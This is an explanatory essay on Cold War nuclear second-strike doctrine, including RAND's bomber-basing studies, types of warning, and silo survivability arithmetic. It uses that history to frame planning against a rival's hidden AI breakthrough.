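# Nuclear second-strike doctrine as a model for AI security planning without warning

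## What do second strike, tactical warning and riding out an attack mean?

Second-strike doctrine is a set of ideas about how a country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack that it may not see coming. American planners developed it in the 1950s, partly through studies of bomber bases at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. They noticed that existing plans worked only if somebody saw the attack coming, and that an attacker had good reason to avoid being seen. They proposed a force that could survive an attack and still retaliate, even without warning.

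Some strategists think that artificial intelligence (AI) now poses a similar problem. A rival state might make a sudden advance in AI and keep it secret, and the first clear sign of it might be its use against another country's government or armed forces. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) borrow openly from the Cold War. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most important intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. Judging such proposals requires some nuclear terms, which even specialists use inconsistently.

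### A bomber base with hours, minutes or no notice

An imaginary air base has forty nuclear-armed bombers. On a normal day thirty are fit to fly, and ten of those are on alert, which means they are fueled, armed and crewed to take off within fifteen minutes. One enemy nuclear missile would destroy everything on the ground, so how many bombers survive depends mostly on how much warning the base gets.

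Suppose intelligence agencies learn, some days ahead, that the opponent is dispersing its nuclear forces and raising their readiness. This is strategic warning, which is notice that an opponent is preparing or likely to attack, typically days to months ahead. The base can repair its ten grounded aircraft and spread all forty among other airfields.

If the agencies miss the preparations, the first news of an attack may come when enemy bombers are already crossing the Arctic. Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun or is about to arrive, typically minutes to hours ahead. The United States built a chain of northern radar stations, the Distant Early Warning Line, to provide it. Government analysts of the period were confident that the line would give bombers enough time to take off, according to a document released by the National Security Archive (2019), which collects declassified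 records. With a few hours' warning, the imaginary base might save the thirty aircraft that can fly.

Missiles cut the time much further. The radars that the United States deployed in the early 1960s to detect them gave about fifteen minutes of warning. The National Security Archive considers that hardly enough for leaders to assess the evidence, decide and pass on an order. But Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, told a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes would allow an emergency conference with the president and the launch of every bomber on alert, along with some missiles. Even if he was right, only the aircraft on alert would escape, or ten of the forty at the imaginary base.

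Finally, there may be no warning at all, for example if the missile comes from a submarine close to the coast. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958), a RAND analyst, expected the Soviet Union to acquire a significant capability for "an essentially warningless attack". Only bombers already in the air would survive such an attack. Wohlstetter cited a figure from 1956 congressional hearings that the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about four percent of the time. At that rate, fewer than two of the forty bombers would be flying, and those might have half-empty tanks and no bombs.

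The time ranges for strategic and tactical warning are conventions, and they have changed. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that Cold War definitions defined warning by the event itself, so tactical warning could come at any point between an attack's launch and its arrival. Some recent writers extend strategic warning to "six months to two years" and tactical warning to days or weeks. Older and newer accounts agree that warning has to reach someone who can act on it while there is still time to act. John Bird, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, said in 2017 that warning that comes too late is not warning.

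### What a government can do with the notice

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's forces before the opponent can use them. A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive a first strike. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's weapons and command system rather than its cities. A first strike is normally counterforce, but a second strike can be too. Global Zero (2020), which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, notes that retaliation could include strikes on nuclear forces that the attacker had held back.

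A government that fears a first strike has four broad choices about when to fire.

| Policy | When leaders order the strike | What the policy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Before the opponent attacks | Strategic warning |
| Launch on warning | When sensors report an attack, before any weapon has landed | Tactical warning |
| Launch under attack | During the attack, after stronger confirmation than one sensor's report | Tactical warning, and commanders who can still give orders |
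| Ride-out | After absorbing the attack | Weapons, leaders and communications that survive |

The terms in the third row have not been used consistently. The National Security Archive points out that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave launch under attack and launch on warning the same definition during the Cold War. The *Acronyms and Glossary* appendix to *MX Missile Basing* (1981), an official American study, in effect did the same by defining launch under attack as launching on receipt of warning. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, used launch under attack for a delayed response, in which commanders waited for confirmation. This narrower meaning is more useful, since waiting for confirmation lowers the risk of acting on a false alarm. Under either meaning, the purpose, as the Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes it, is to respond before the attack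 destroys most of the nuclear force, its command system and even the president.

Riding out an attack means accepting that loss, or part of it, before deciding how to respond. By then, leaders know that the attack is real, and they have more time to choose. Soviet defence officials saw the extra time as an advantage, according to the National Security Archive. Many American defence officials disliked the idea of riding out an attack. An earlier National Security Archive collection describes launch on warning as a position just short of preemption that let them avoid it.

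Bombers complicate the scheme slightly because, unlike missiles, they can be launched without committing anyone to war. Under positive control, which the Air Force first called "fail-safe", bombers sent out on warning turn back unless they receive a further order to attack. The imaginary base can therefore launch its bombers on an uncertain alarm and recover them if the alarm proves false.

### Why deterrence depends on what would be left

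Deterrence works by persuading an opponent that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. Its likely losses depend on which forces can still retaliate afterwards. Of the forty bombers at the imaginary base, only one or two would survive an attack without warning, so an opponent able to launch one has only those to fear. Buying forty more for the same runway would double the cost but, at the same survival rate, add only one or two survivors. The attacker could destroy the rest without using any more missiles.

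A new base would force the attacker to use another missile, but Wohlstetter thought this a poor trade for the defender. He estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, would cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while an intercontinental missile that could eliminate the squadron would cost perhaps sixteen million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender would still spend at least ten times as much as the attacker.

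The journalist Richard Rovere had taken the opposite view. If the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, Rovere wrote, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an "insane adventurer" would attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even with the ten bombers in very strong shelters at ten separate sites, he put the chance of any one surviving at about one in a million. The Russians could fire a thousand missiles at each bomber, so if the shots are independent, each missile needs only about a 1.4 percent chance of destroying its target to produce odds of that order. Rovere's numbers were extreme, so the calculation does not prove that small forces can never deter, but it does show that the size of a force before an attack is a poor guide to its deterrent value unless one also knows its chance of surviving.

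Strategists call that chance survivability, or more exactly, the ability of a force or system to keep enough of its function after an attack to do its job. "Enough" can be a small fraction. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single missile submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker that destroyed every other weapon but missed one submarine would still face a catastrophe.

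A vulnerable force can also make war more likely. If two countries could each destroy the other's retaliatory forces by striking first, each would have reason to strike early, because waiting could be fatal. Wohlstetter compared them to gunfighters in a Western. If both forces could survive a first strike, neither side would have that reason, and both could respond patiently to an ambiguous alarm.

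### What an AI breakthrough is, and how much outsiders can see

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Its core is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, which are called the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, outlines the training process in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A language model first absorbs large amounts of internet text, then learns by trial and error to solve harder and harder problems.

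Both stages take enormous computing power, in practice many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Running the finished model also takes computing power, so a thief with the weights might be able to run only a few copies of it. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states that steal American systems.

An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method that sharply raises what AI can do with the same computing power. It is much harder to observe than a missile field, which consists of large fixed structures that satellites can photograph and analysts can count. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that progress in AI sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders struggle to assess it. Data centres themselves are hard to hide, and Kreps suggests tracking computing power and energy use as a partial remedy.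 But such tracking is most likely to miss algorithmic breakthroughs, because a data centre could use the same amount of electricity before and after adopting a new method.

Discoveries made *with* AI could be harder still to spot. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, imagine six mathematicians trying to break a code. At best, the team might spend about a million dollars to produce one long-shot idea. By their estimate, AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. The estimate doesn't cover whether any of the thousand would work, but such a small effort would leave very little for a foreign intelligence service to notice.

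Researchers disagree about how secret such advances would be. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, assume that breakthroughs toward AGI will be fairly visible, because private companies lead the work and have commercial reasons to publicise it. They concede that a visible commercial sector could help hide military projects. Generous and colleagues, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, assume that other countries would try to hide any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage, and add that the United States has almost no ability to forecast one. Both assumptions could be correct for different kinds of advance.

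Recent experience gives the pessimists some support. The Chinese model DeepSeek surprised the world in 2025, according to NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, although its article argues that nobody should have been surprised. In June 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that China and Japan had closed on the American lead faster than intelligence agencies expected. These cases mostly concern models that companies had announced or released, so they suggest that observers misjudge how fast rivals progress but don't show that a rival has hidden a decisive advance. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models in private, but this was conjecture.

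### Warning of a capability and warning of its use

In the comparison with nuclear strategy, AI progress corresponds to building a weapon, and hostile use of AI corresponds to an attack. "Warning" can refer to either. Warning of a capability is notice that a rival has, or will soon have, the means to cause some kind of harm. Warning of use is notice that the rival is preparing to cause that harm or has begun to.

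In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND asked US senators what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million top programmers. The announcement would be warning of a capability. Mitre also described a possible "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on computer networks so effective that the victim could not reply in kind. Signs that a rival was preparing or starting such a strike would be warning of the capability's use, which the laboratory's announcement would not provide.

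A country can have the first kind of warning without the second. American planners in the 1950s knew that the Soviet Union had bombers and was developing missiles, but they feared they would miss the attack itself. AI has already produced a smaller case. Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts how Chinese state-sponsored actors used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, for a largely automated espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. Claude was a well-known product, but the public learned of the campaign only after the event, when Anthropic disclosed it in November 2025.

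Warning of a capability can also fail, as it sometimes did with nuclear weapons. In 1956 the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett wrote that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. Two years later, Wohlstetter observed, everyone knew that the missiles would carry them, and much of Blackett's optimism about deterrence had rested on the mistake. A change in warhead design had altered what a missile could do, much as a new training method might alter what a data centre can do.

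A state preempts when it sees signs that an attack is imminent. A preventive attack is an attack or act of sabotage meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The trigger is signs of a growing capability, perhaps years before any hostile use and perhaps when the rival intends none. A government that treats news of a foreign breakthrough as news of an attack has moved from preemption to prevention.

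The hardest case for AI planners is the one in which both kinds of warning fail. In that case, the crews at a bomber base would learn that the enemy has missiles only when the first one lands. AI planners have to work out how to prepare for a rival's advance that may first become visible when it is used, with no earlier announcement, test or leak to prompt a defence.

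## Why did American planners in the 1950s stop counting on warning?

In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND how Strategic Air Command should base its bombers overseas. Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, offered the question to Albert Wohlstetter, then a new consultant. Wohlstetter first took it for a routine logistics problem but changed his mind over a weekend, as Zarate and Sokolski (2009) recount in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter's writings.

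The Air Force already planned to move its main bombers, the B-47s, from some 30 bases in the United States to about 70 overseas if war came. A B-47 could attack a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but the bases in the United States were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry. Congress had appropriated $3.5 billion for new bases at home and abroad in fiscal year 1952 alone.

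Wohlstetter's team measured how far each base was from its targets, from the best entry points into Soviet airspace, from its supplies and from Soviet airfields. The distance to Soviet airfields shifted the study's focus from supplying the bases to whether they would survive an attack, because a base close to its targets is also close to the enemy's bombers.

### Four ways to base the same bombers

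*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954, RAND R-266) compared four bomber basing systems for the years 1956 to 1961. All four kept the bombers in the United States in peacetime. In wartime the bombers would move to advanced bases near the Soviet Union, move to intermediate bases further back, or fly from home and refuel either from tanker aircraft or during brief stops overseas.

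The team gave each system the same job of destroying a set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers attacked American bases. The Soviet side always struck first. The team worked out how many bombers, tankers and bases each system would need, including spare bombers to replace those destroyed on the ground, and what this would cost over three years. They repeated the calculation for different numbers of Soviet atomic bombs.

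| Soviet bombs aimed at the bomber force | Refuelling in the air | Refuelling on the ground overseas | Advanced overseas bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $40.1 billion; 22 spare B-47s | $22.4 billion; 40 spare B-47s | $32.5 billion; 580 spare B-47s |
| 120 | $45.9 billion; 256 | $26.4 billion; 395 | $47.1 billion; 1,500 |
| 240 | $63.7 billion; 977 | $34.3 billion; 913 | $64.4 billion; 3,020 |

Against 240 bombs, the advanced overseas system needed 4,313 B-47s, seven in ten to replace aircraft lost on the ground. That row is somewhat biased against the overseas system because the team assumed that Soviet bombers would strike its bases twice for every American strike. The team did not make that assumption in the middle row, where the overseas system still cost almost twice as much as refuelling on the ground.

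Using tankers to refuel the B-47 in the air extended its reach from 1,750 to 5,200 nautical miles but multiplied its cost by ten, whereas a refuelling base added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing. Intermediate bases did worst, because the bombers had to fly further and were still hardly any safer. Moving bases further from the Soviet Union reduced the number of raids that Soviet aircraft could fly, which would have helped against ordinary explosives, but a single atomic bomb could wreck a base full of parked aircraft.

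Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended refuelling bombers on the ground. They would spend only two or three hours at the bases nearest the Soviet Union, at irregular times, so an attacker would rarely find them there.

This system still depended on tactical warning. The team estimated that one mass raid with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers at their American bases, but less than 20 percent if adequate warning allowed the aircraft to leave. Bases overseas would seldom get enough warning for that. In effect, the recommendation moved the bombers to where warning was longest. To speed up the departure, the team also proposed that the bombers evacuate automatically whenever American radar showed an unusual number of unidentified aircraft, even if this meant two or three false alarms a year.

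American planners expected evacuation to remain workable through the 1950s. They foresaw a "practically warningless" missile in the 1960s and expected that evacuation would no longer be enough against it.

### Missiles that arrive without warning

In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) considered a Soviet attack with intercontinental missiles. No country had yet flown one, so they assumed the Soviet missiles would be like those in recent American design proposals. Improved radars near the targets might detect such a missile two and a half to three minutes before impact, which "would barely permit even prayer".

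RAND calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles, fired together, could destroy more than 80 percent of American strategic bombers. Arming them would take less than a third of the bombs that Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have in 1960. None of the defences planned for the 1950s would help, including those RAND had recommended, because they all needed more time than a missile attack would allow.

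Wohlstetter and Hoffman also saw that a vulnerable force could bring on a war. They wrote that it would make both sides "rather trigger happy" and was "an urgent invitation" to attack. They proposed to protect the aircraft with underground shelters, which would take advantage of the early missiles' poor accuracy and work even without warning.

### Could intelligence or distant radar fill the gap?

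RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (R-290, 1956) contains the fullest case against relying on strategic warning. A government that expects only three minutes of tactical warning might hope for days of strategic warning instead.

Its main argument is that signs of an attack are ambiguous until the attacker can no longer turn back. Until then, an opponent can abandon its preparations or recall its forces, so when intelligence officers are asked whether the Soviet Union will attack, they can at best answer "Perhaps". The opponent can also hide the signs with tighter security, or fly frequent training flights so that real preparations look normal. Even clear signs of activity could mean that the Soviet Union is preparing to defend itself against an American attack.

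A president could not start a nuclear war on evidence like this. Putting bombers on alert was a smaller step, but it used up scarce crews and mechanics and interrupted training. RAND favoured graded responses, with mild, reversible steps on weak evidence and stronger steps as the evidence improved. But where survival depended on an alert, the alert could not wait for strategic warning.

Counting on warning also posed a problem for deterrence. Intelligence sources are secret, so even if the United States could be sure of learning about an attack in advance, Soviet leaders would not know this and could not be deterred by it.

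Radar had different weaknesses. The Distant Early Warning Line faced north, and RAND expected the Soviet Bear bomber to have a range of about 12,400 nautical miles by 1960 with one refuelling, enough to fly around the end of the line and approach from the south. Soviet aircraft could also cross the ocean sections of the line on routine flights until a crossing no longer served as a warning of attack.

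RAND's analysts tested the bomber force against many imaginary attacks, and worked out routes, altitudes, winds and navigation points on maps.

| Imaginary attack | Notice at the bomber bases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1956: 56 bombers, flying mostly alone | Almost none | 86 percent of bombers damaged or destroyed |
| 1956: 148 bombers, avoiding radar | About 30 minutes on average | 95 percent of aircraft lost |
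| 1961: 300 bombers, avoiding the northern radar line | Under an hour at more than half the bases | About 70 percent of bombers lost if none are on alert |
| 1961: 250 missiles | Minutes at most | About 70 percent of bombers and tankers damaged |
| 1961: 500 bombers, crossing the northern radar line | More than four hours on average | Most aircraft escape, but only 12 percent are ready to fight |

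In the last case, the radar line gives warning, but the bombers still cannot retaliate properly. Many take off without a full crew or a working bombing system. They land at scattered airfields where they may find no fuel, spare parts or mechanics, and where a second Soviet wave can attack them.

RAND therefore recommended about fifty measures in four groups. The first would force the enemy to send a larger and more visible raid. The others would improve warning, speed up the response to it, and help the surviving bombers regroup and attack. The four groups would work only in combination. A more visible raid helps only if radar is in the right place, radar helps only if the bombers can leave quickly, and leaving quickly achieves little if they have nowhere to refuel. The whole programme would cost about five percent of what the Air Force already planned to spend on Strategic Air Command and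 its defence.

Several of the measures improved warning. One was a $3 million network of detectors that would alert every base as soon as a nuclear bomb exploded at any of them. RAND had decided that the force should get as much warning as possible and should still survive if none came.

### The argument of "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

These studies were secret, but Wohlstetter made the argument publicly in 1958 in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", and *Foreign Affairs* printed a version in January 1959. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Zarate and Sokolski quote, thought it was probably the most important article in the history of American strategic thought.

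Supporters and critics of American defence policy both believed that a general nuclear war was extremely unlikely, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and such a war would be suicidal. Wohlstetter agreed that war would be terrible but denied that this alone prevented it, since only a force capable of a second strike deters. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States hurried to build more bombers and missiles. Wohlstetter thought this confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first.

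He then listed what a retaliating force has to do. It must:

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime, without too many accidents or false alarms;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission;
5. get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
6. destroy its targets despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

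A force must overcome every one of these obstacles to retaliate. Solving one problem can make another worse. Scattering weapons widely, for instance, helps them survive but may require the government to loosen its control over them, which raises the risk of an accident. Protection also costs money, and a government that spends too much on overcoming one obstacle can afford fewer weapons to face the rest. This is why Wohlstetter expected no single weapon to solve the problem, not even the Polaris submarine missile or the Minuteman land-based missile, which enthusiasts were already presenting as the answer.

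The attacker can study all six obstacles and choose the time and method that suit it best. Wohlstetter thought commentators were confusing American uncertainty with Soviet uncertainty when they argued that the many uncertainties of a surprise attack would deter the Soviet Union. Soviet planners would know how many missiles they had and how accurate those missiles were, even if Americans did not.

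He most sharply criticised the attacks that Western writers chose to imagine. In these accounts Soviet bombers came over the Arctic in one mass, straight through the American radar, perhaps after days of visible troop movements. He called these "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". Official planners had made the same mistake. RAND had complained two years earlier that some war games, even at the highest levels, fixed the amount of warning in advance and did not let the enemy player try to reduce it. Many of these games sent the attackers directly into American defences to give the defenders practice. The United States then appeared to retaliate successfully, and officials took comfort from the result.

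The United States planned to station two medium-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, in Europe. They would be close to the Soviet Union, with very little warning of an attack and, according to press reports, no bomb-resistant shelters. Their liquid oxygen could not stay in the missile for long, so each launch would need preparation. Nobody could recall the missiles after launch, so leaders would need stronger evidence before firing, and several allied governments might have to agree. Because the missiles probably could not retaliate after a surprise attack but could take part in one, Wohlstetter warned in an article in Zarate and Sokolski's collection that they might provoke a war instead of deterring it.

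Some readers missed Wohlstetter's point that protection mattered more than numbers. *Air Force* magazine reprinted his article in February 1959 with an introduction by the magazine's editor, John Loosbrock. Loosbrock agreed that a force should be judged by what would remain after an attack, but he used the article to argue against people who thought a small nuclear force was sufficient, and concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". He also rejected Wohlstetter's call for better conventional forces, because the money would come out of the strategic budget.

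### Was a surprise attack likely?

Bernard Brodie, a colleague at RAND and one of the first theorists of nuclear deterrence, objected that an attack was very unlikely without a political crisis first. Governments do not usually start wars for no reason, and a serious quarrel would give the United States time to put its forces on alert. If Brodie was right, RAND's scenarios of attacks on bomber bases that were not on alert were nearly as artificial as the mass raids over the Arctic.

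An attack can still come as a surprise during a crisis, as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor did. In late November 1941, according to RAND, an American staff conference judged that Japan was unlikely to attack soon because the risks to Japan were too great. Japanese planners had been debating whether their chances of success were closer to 60 or 40 percent. Most leaned towards 40, but they went ahead anyway. The Americans knew about the crisis but misjudged how much risk Japan would accept.

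An alert would also have saved only part of the force. The Air Force hoped to keep at most one-third of its bombers ready. RAND calculated that if these could take off within fifteen minutes, nearly all of them would escape an attack by 300 bombers, but the attackers would destroy almost all the rest. Whether that was enough depends on what would have deterred Soviet leaders. A third of 1,600 medium bombers is more than 500 aircraft. Even the raid by 56 bombers, which damaged or destroyed 86 percent, would have left about 220 from a force of that size. RAND expected follow-up attacks to knock out many of the survivors, but a Soviet leader who relied on that would have been risking his country. The studies give much better evidence about how many bombers would survive than about the number needed to deter an attack.

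P. M. S. Blackett, the British physicist whose optimism Wohlstetter had criticised, replied in the magazine *Encounter* in 1961. Blackett objected to worst-case reasoning, in which an analyst works out the most damaging attack an enemy could make and plans as if it were the one to expect. The method has no obvious stopping point, because a clever analyst can always imagine a more damaging attack. It also encourages the other side to do the same, and each government then sees the other's precautions as evidence of bad intentions.

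R-290 is partly open to this criticism. RAND used low or moderate estimates of Soviet numbers and generous estimates of American defences, but it assumed that Soviet planners were highly skilled. In the raid by 56 bombers, the crews approach singly and at night, exploit gaps between radar stations and even avoid the waters where the New England fishing fleet normally works. No air force had ever tried anything like it. The analysts allowed for breakdowns and mistakes, and only 102 of the 148 bombers in the other 1956 raid delivered a bomb. They also modelled a much cruder attack, in which 300 bombers made little effort to avoid detection. Only 37 percent of the American force got away, and hardly any of those aircraft were ready to fight. The bases of 1956 were therefore vulnerable even to a mediocre plan, if the Soviet Union was willing to try one.

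The estimates for later years turned out to be much less accurate. In the late 1950s American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and the supposed missile gap became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961 a new National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. Wohlstetter and Hoffman's attack needed about 150 missiles and the one in R-290 used 250, so neither could have happened in 1961. The Soviet Union had also built far fewer than the 500 heavy bombers in RAND's largest raid.

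These errors weaken the claim that deterrence was in danger in the early 1960s. They have much less effect on the argument that an unprotected force is dangerous, because the Soviet Union did acquire hundreds of missiles later in the decade. RAND expected the threat too early, which mattered for policy because a government that expects a threat in 1961 will buy weapons and alarm its opponent sooner than one that expects it in 1967.

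The best reply to all three objections is that an opponent's intentions can change in weeks, while a country's military posture (where its forces are, how well it protects them and how quickly they can act) takes years to change. RAND did not think a Soviet attack was imminent, and it treated that as a judgment about Soviet intentions rather than capability. It also pointed out that in 1956 nothing decisive could be done about that year's bases. A government that waits for proof of hostile intent will have to meet the threat with whatever it decided to build several years earlier.

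This reply works well for RAND's own programme, which was cheap compared with the force it protected. The immediate request was smaller still, under $60 million to begin the research, testing, prototypes and diplomatic negotiations that would take longest. If the Soviet threat grew slowly, the Air Force could delay the rest and lose little. The reply is a much weaker reason to match every missile an opponent might build, because the cost of an overestimate then grows with the estimate. RAND avoided that question, saying explicitly that it had not studied how large the bomber force should be.

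## How can a force survive an attack that nobody saw coming?

By the late 1960s the US nuclear force met many of the requirements on Wohlstetter's list. About 1,000 Minuteman missiles stood in underground silos, 41 submarines carried Polaris missiles, and part of the bomber fleet waited on runway alert. The silos and the submarines at sea needed no warning to survive an attack, but the bombers still did.

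Planners had eight main ways to protect such a force. They could strengthen each weapon's shelter (hardening), spread the weapons out (dispersal), keep them moving (mobility), hide them (concealment) or surround them with decoys (deception). They could also build several kinds of force so that no single method of attack would destroy them all (redundancy), shoot down incoming weapons (active defence), and restore damaged forces and communications afterwards (reconstitution). Most systems combine several of these because each has a weakness an opponent can exploit.

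### Hardening, and the arithmetic of a silo

A missile silo is a concrete shaft in the ground with a thick door on top. Engineers rate its hardness by the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) puts the Minuteman silos at up to 2,000 psi. To destroy one, a Soviet half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 metres. Parked aircraft are much more fragile. *MX Missile Basing* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1981), a study for Congress, modelled aircraft that would fail at 2 psi. The same Soviet warhead produces about 5 psi five kilometres away.

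Hardening works together with dispersal. Minuteman silos stood about eight kilometres apart on average, so an attacker needed at least one accurate warhead per missile. Leitenberg (2026) points out that a country may be able for many years to destroy an opponent's missile on the surface, then lose that ability when the opponent moves the missile into a silo.

A silo's chance of surviving depends on two distances. The lethal radius, R, is the greatest distance at which an explosion still destroys the target. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the median miss distance, so half of all warheads land closer than this and half land farther away. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula for the chance that a working warhead destroys its target:

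1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

The formula treats misses as scattering evenly in all directions around the target. Multiplying the result by the missile's reliability gives p, the chance that a warhead assigned to a silo destroys it. If the attacker aims k warheads at each of N silos, the expected number of surviving silos is:

N(1 − p)^k

Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and 80 percent of the warheads work. If the CEP (the radius within which half of working warheads land) equals the lethal radius, a working warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its silo. The chance that any given warhead destroys its silo, p, is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Each silo has a 0.6 chance of surviving each warhead, so on average 360 silos survive both (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.6).

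| Attack on 1,000 silos, reliability 0.8 | p | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| CEP equal to R, two warheads per silo | 0.40 | 360 |
| CEP equal to R, four warheads per silo | 0.40 | About 130 |
| CEP half of R, two warheads per silo | 0.75 | About 62 |
| Perfect accuracy, two warheads per silo | 0.80 | 40 |

The attacker gains more by halving the miss distance than by doubling the number of warheads. Increasing the explosive yield is less effective than improving accuracy because the lethal radius grows with roughly the cube root of the yield, so doubling the radius takes about eight times the yield. The silo's designers would need to make the silo roughly eight times as resistant to blast to offset a halving of the miss distance.

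McRae's *Stability a Criterion for Evaluating Inspection and Control Systems*, an American government paper from October 1958, concluded that better missiles would make surprise attack more tempting unless bases were hardened and better arranged, and shelters and active defences improved. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) estimated how much accuracy affected a silo's chance of survival. A one-megaton warhead with a CEP (the radius within which half of warheads are expected to land) of 1,200 feet had less than an even chance of destroying a 2,000-psi silo, but at 600 feet its chance rose to almost 90 percent.

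Accuracy became more dangerous once a single missile could carry several warheads. According to the Congressional Budget Office, an attacker in the 1960s would have disarmed itself by striking silos, because it would have used more missiles than it destroyed. In the first row of the table, an attacker with one warhead per missile fires 2,000 missiles to destroy 640. With ten warheads per missile, it needs only 200 to destroy the same 640. The United States was the first to deploy missiles with multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1975.

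### How far to trust the formula

The formula for survivors holds only if each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others. One of the two reasons Bunn and Tsipis gave to doubt this is fratricide, in which the first explosion over a silo destroys the second warhead or throws it off course. Debris large enough to destroy a warhead can take up to 20 minutes to fall back to the ground, and the second warhead would hit it at about six kilometres a second. If the attacker waits for the debris to settle, the defender may launch its surviving missiles first.

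The other reason is that warheads can share an error. If Soviet mapmakers had placed a missile field slightly too far south, every warhead aimed at that field would have landed too far south. Random misses tend to average out over 2,000 warheads, but a shared error does not, which makes the result of the attack much harder to predict.

Bunn and Tsipis worked through an attack on the 1,000 Minuteman silos with the best Soviet warheads of the time, two to a silo. If every warhead worked, the attack would destroy 86 percent of the silos. A more realistic reliability of 75 percent lowered this to 72 percent. The figure fell to 45 percent when they added a little fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables another, and assumed that accuracy, reliability, yield and silo hardness were all somewhat less favorable to the attacker than expected. The number of surviving missiles ranged from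 140 to 550, depending on assumptions that no Soviet planner could test beforehand, and no silo had ever faced a real nuclear explosion.

The defence official Paul Nitze used the simple formulas in an influential 1976 article to warn that a Soviet first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles. Snyder notes that critics soon found his analysis left out important factors, and that later evidence showed Americans had exaggerated what Soviet missiles could do. But the attacker's uncertainty protected the silos only while its weapons were barely accurate enough to destroy them. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that if the Soviet Union halved its miss distance, it would destroy more than 80 percent of the silos, even with some fratricide and bad luck.

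Weapons have since become so accurate that destroying a silo may not require a nuclear warhead. Snyder calculated that an American Tomahawk cruise missile with a conventional warhead and a CEP of three metres would have a 99.8 percent chance of destroying a missile in a Russian or Chinese silo, if it arrived and worked. Under the least favourable assumptions, including a CEP of four metres, the chance was 80 percent. A silo still forces an attacker to use at least one very accurate weapon on each missile, but no longer gives much assurance that the missile will survive.

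### Hiding at sea

Polaris submarines protected their missiles by hiding them instead. The first went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles. A nearby nuclear explosion could sink a submarine, but the attacker has to know where to aim. While the submarine stays hidden, more accurate missiles are of little use against it, and its crew doesn't need warning of an attack.

In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment looked for technology that would let the Soviet Union attack missile submarines effectively. It found none that existed or was expected, but it could not rule out an unforeseen breakthrough. AI-aided tracking might now contribute to one. Such a breakthrough could threaten a whole fleet at once, whereas an attacker has to destroy silos one by one.

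Submarines also spend much of their time in port. The Office of Technology Assessment studied a fleet of 51 small submarines with four missiles each, and expected about 28 to be at sea at any time. A surprise attack on their bases could destroy most of the rest, leaving about 112 of the 204 missiles. The planner therefore has to count the submarines at sea on an ordinary day.

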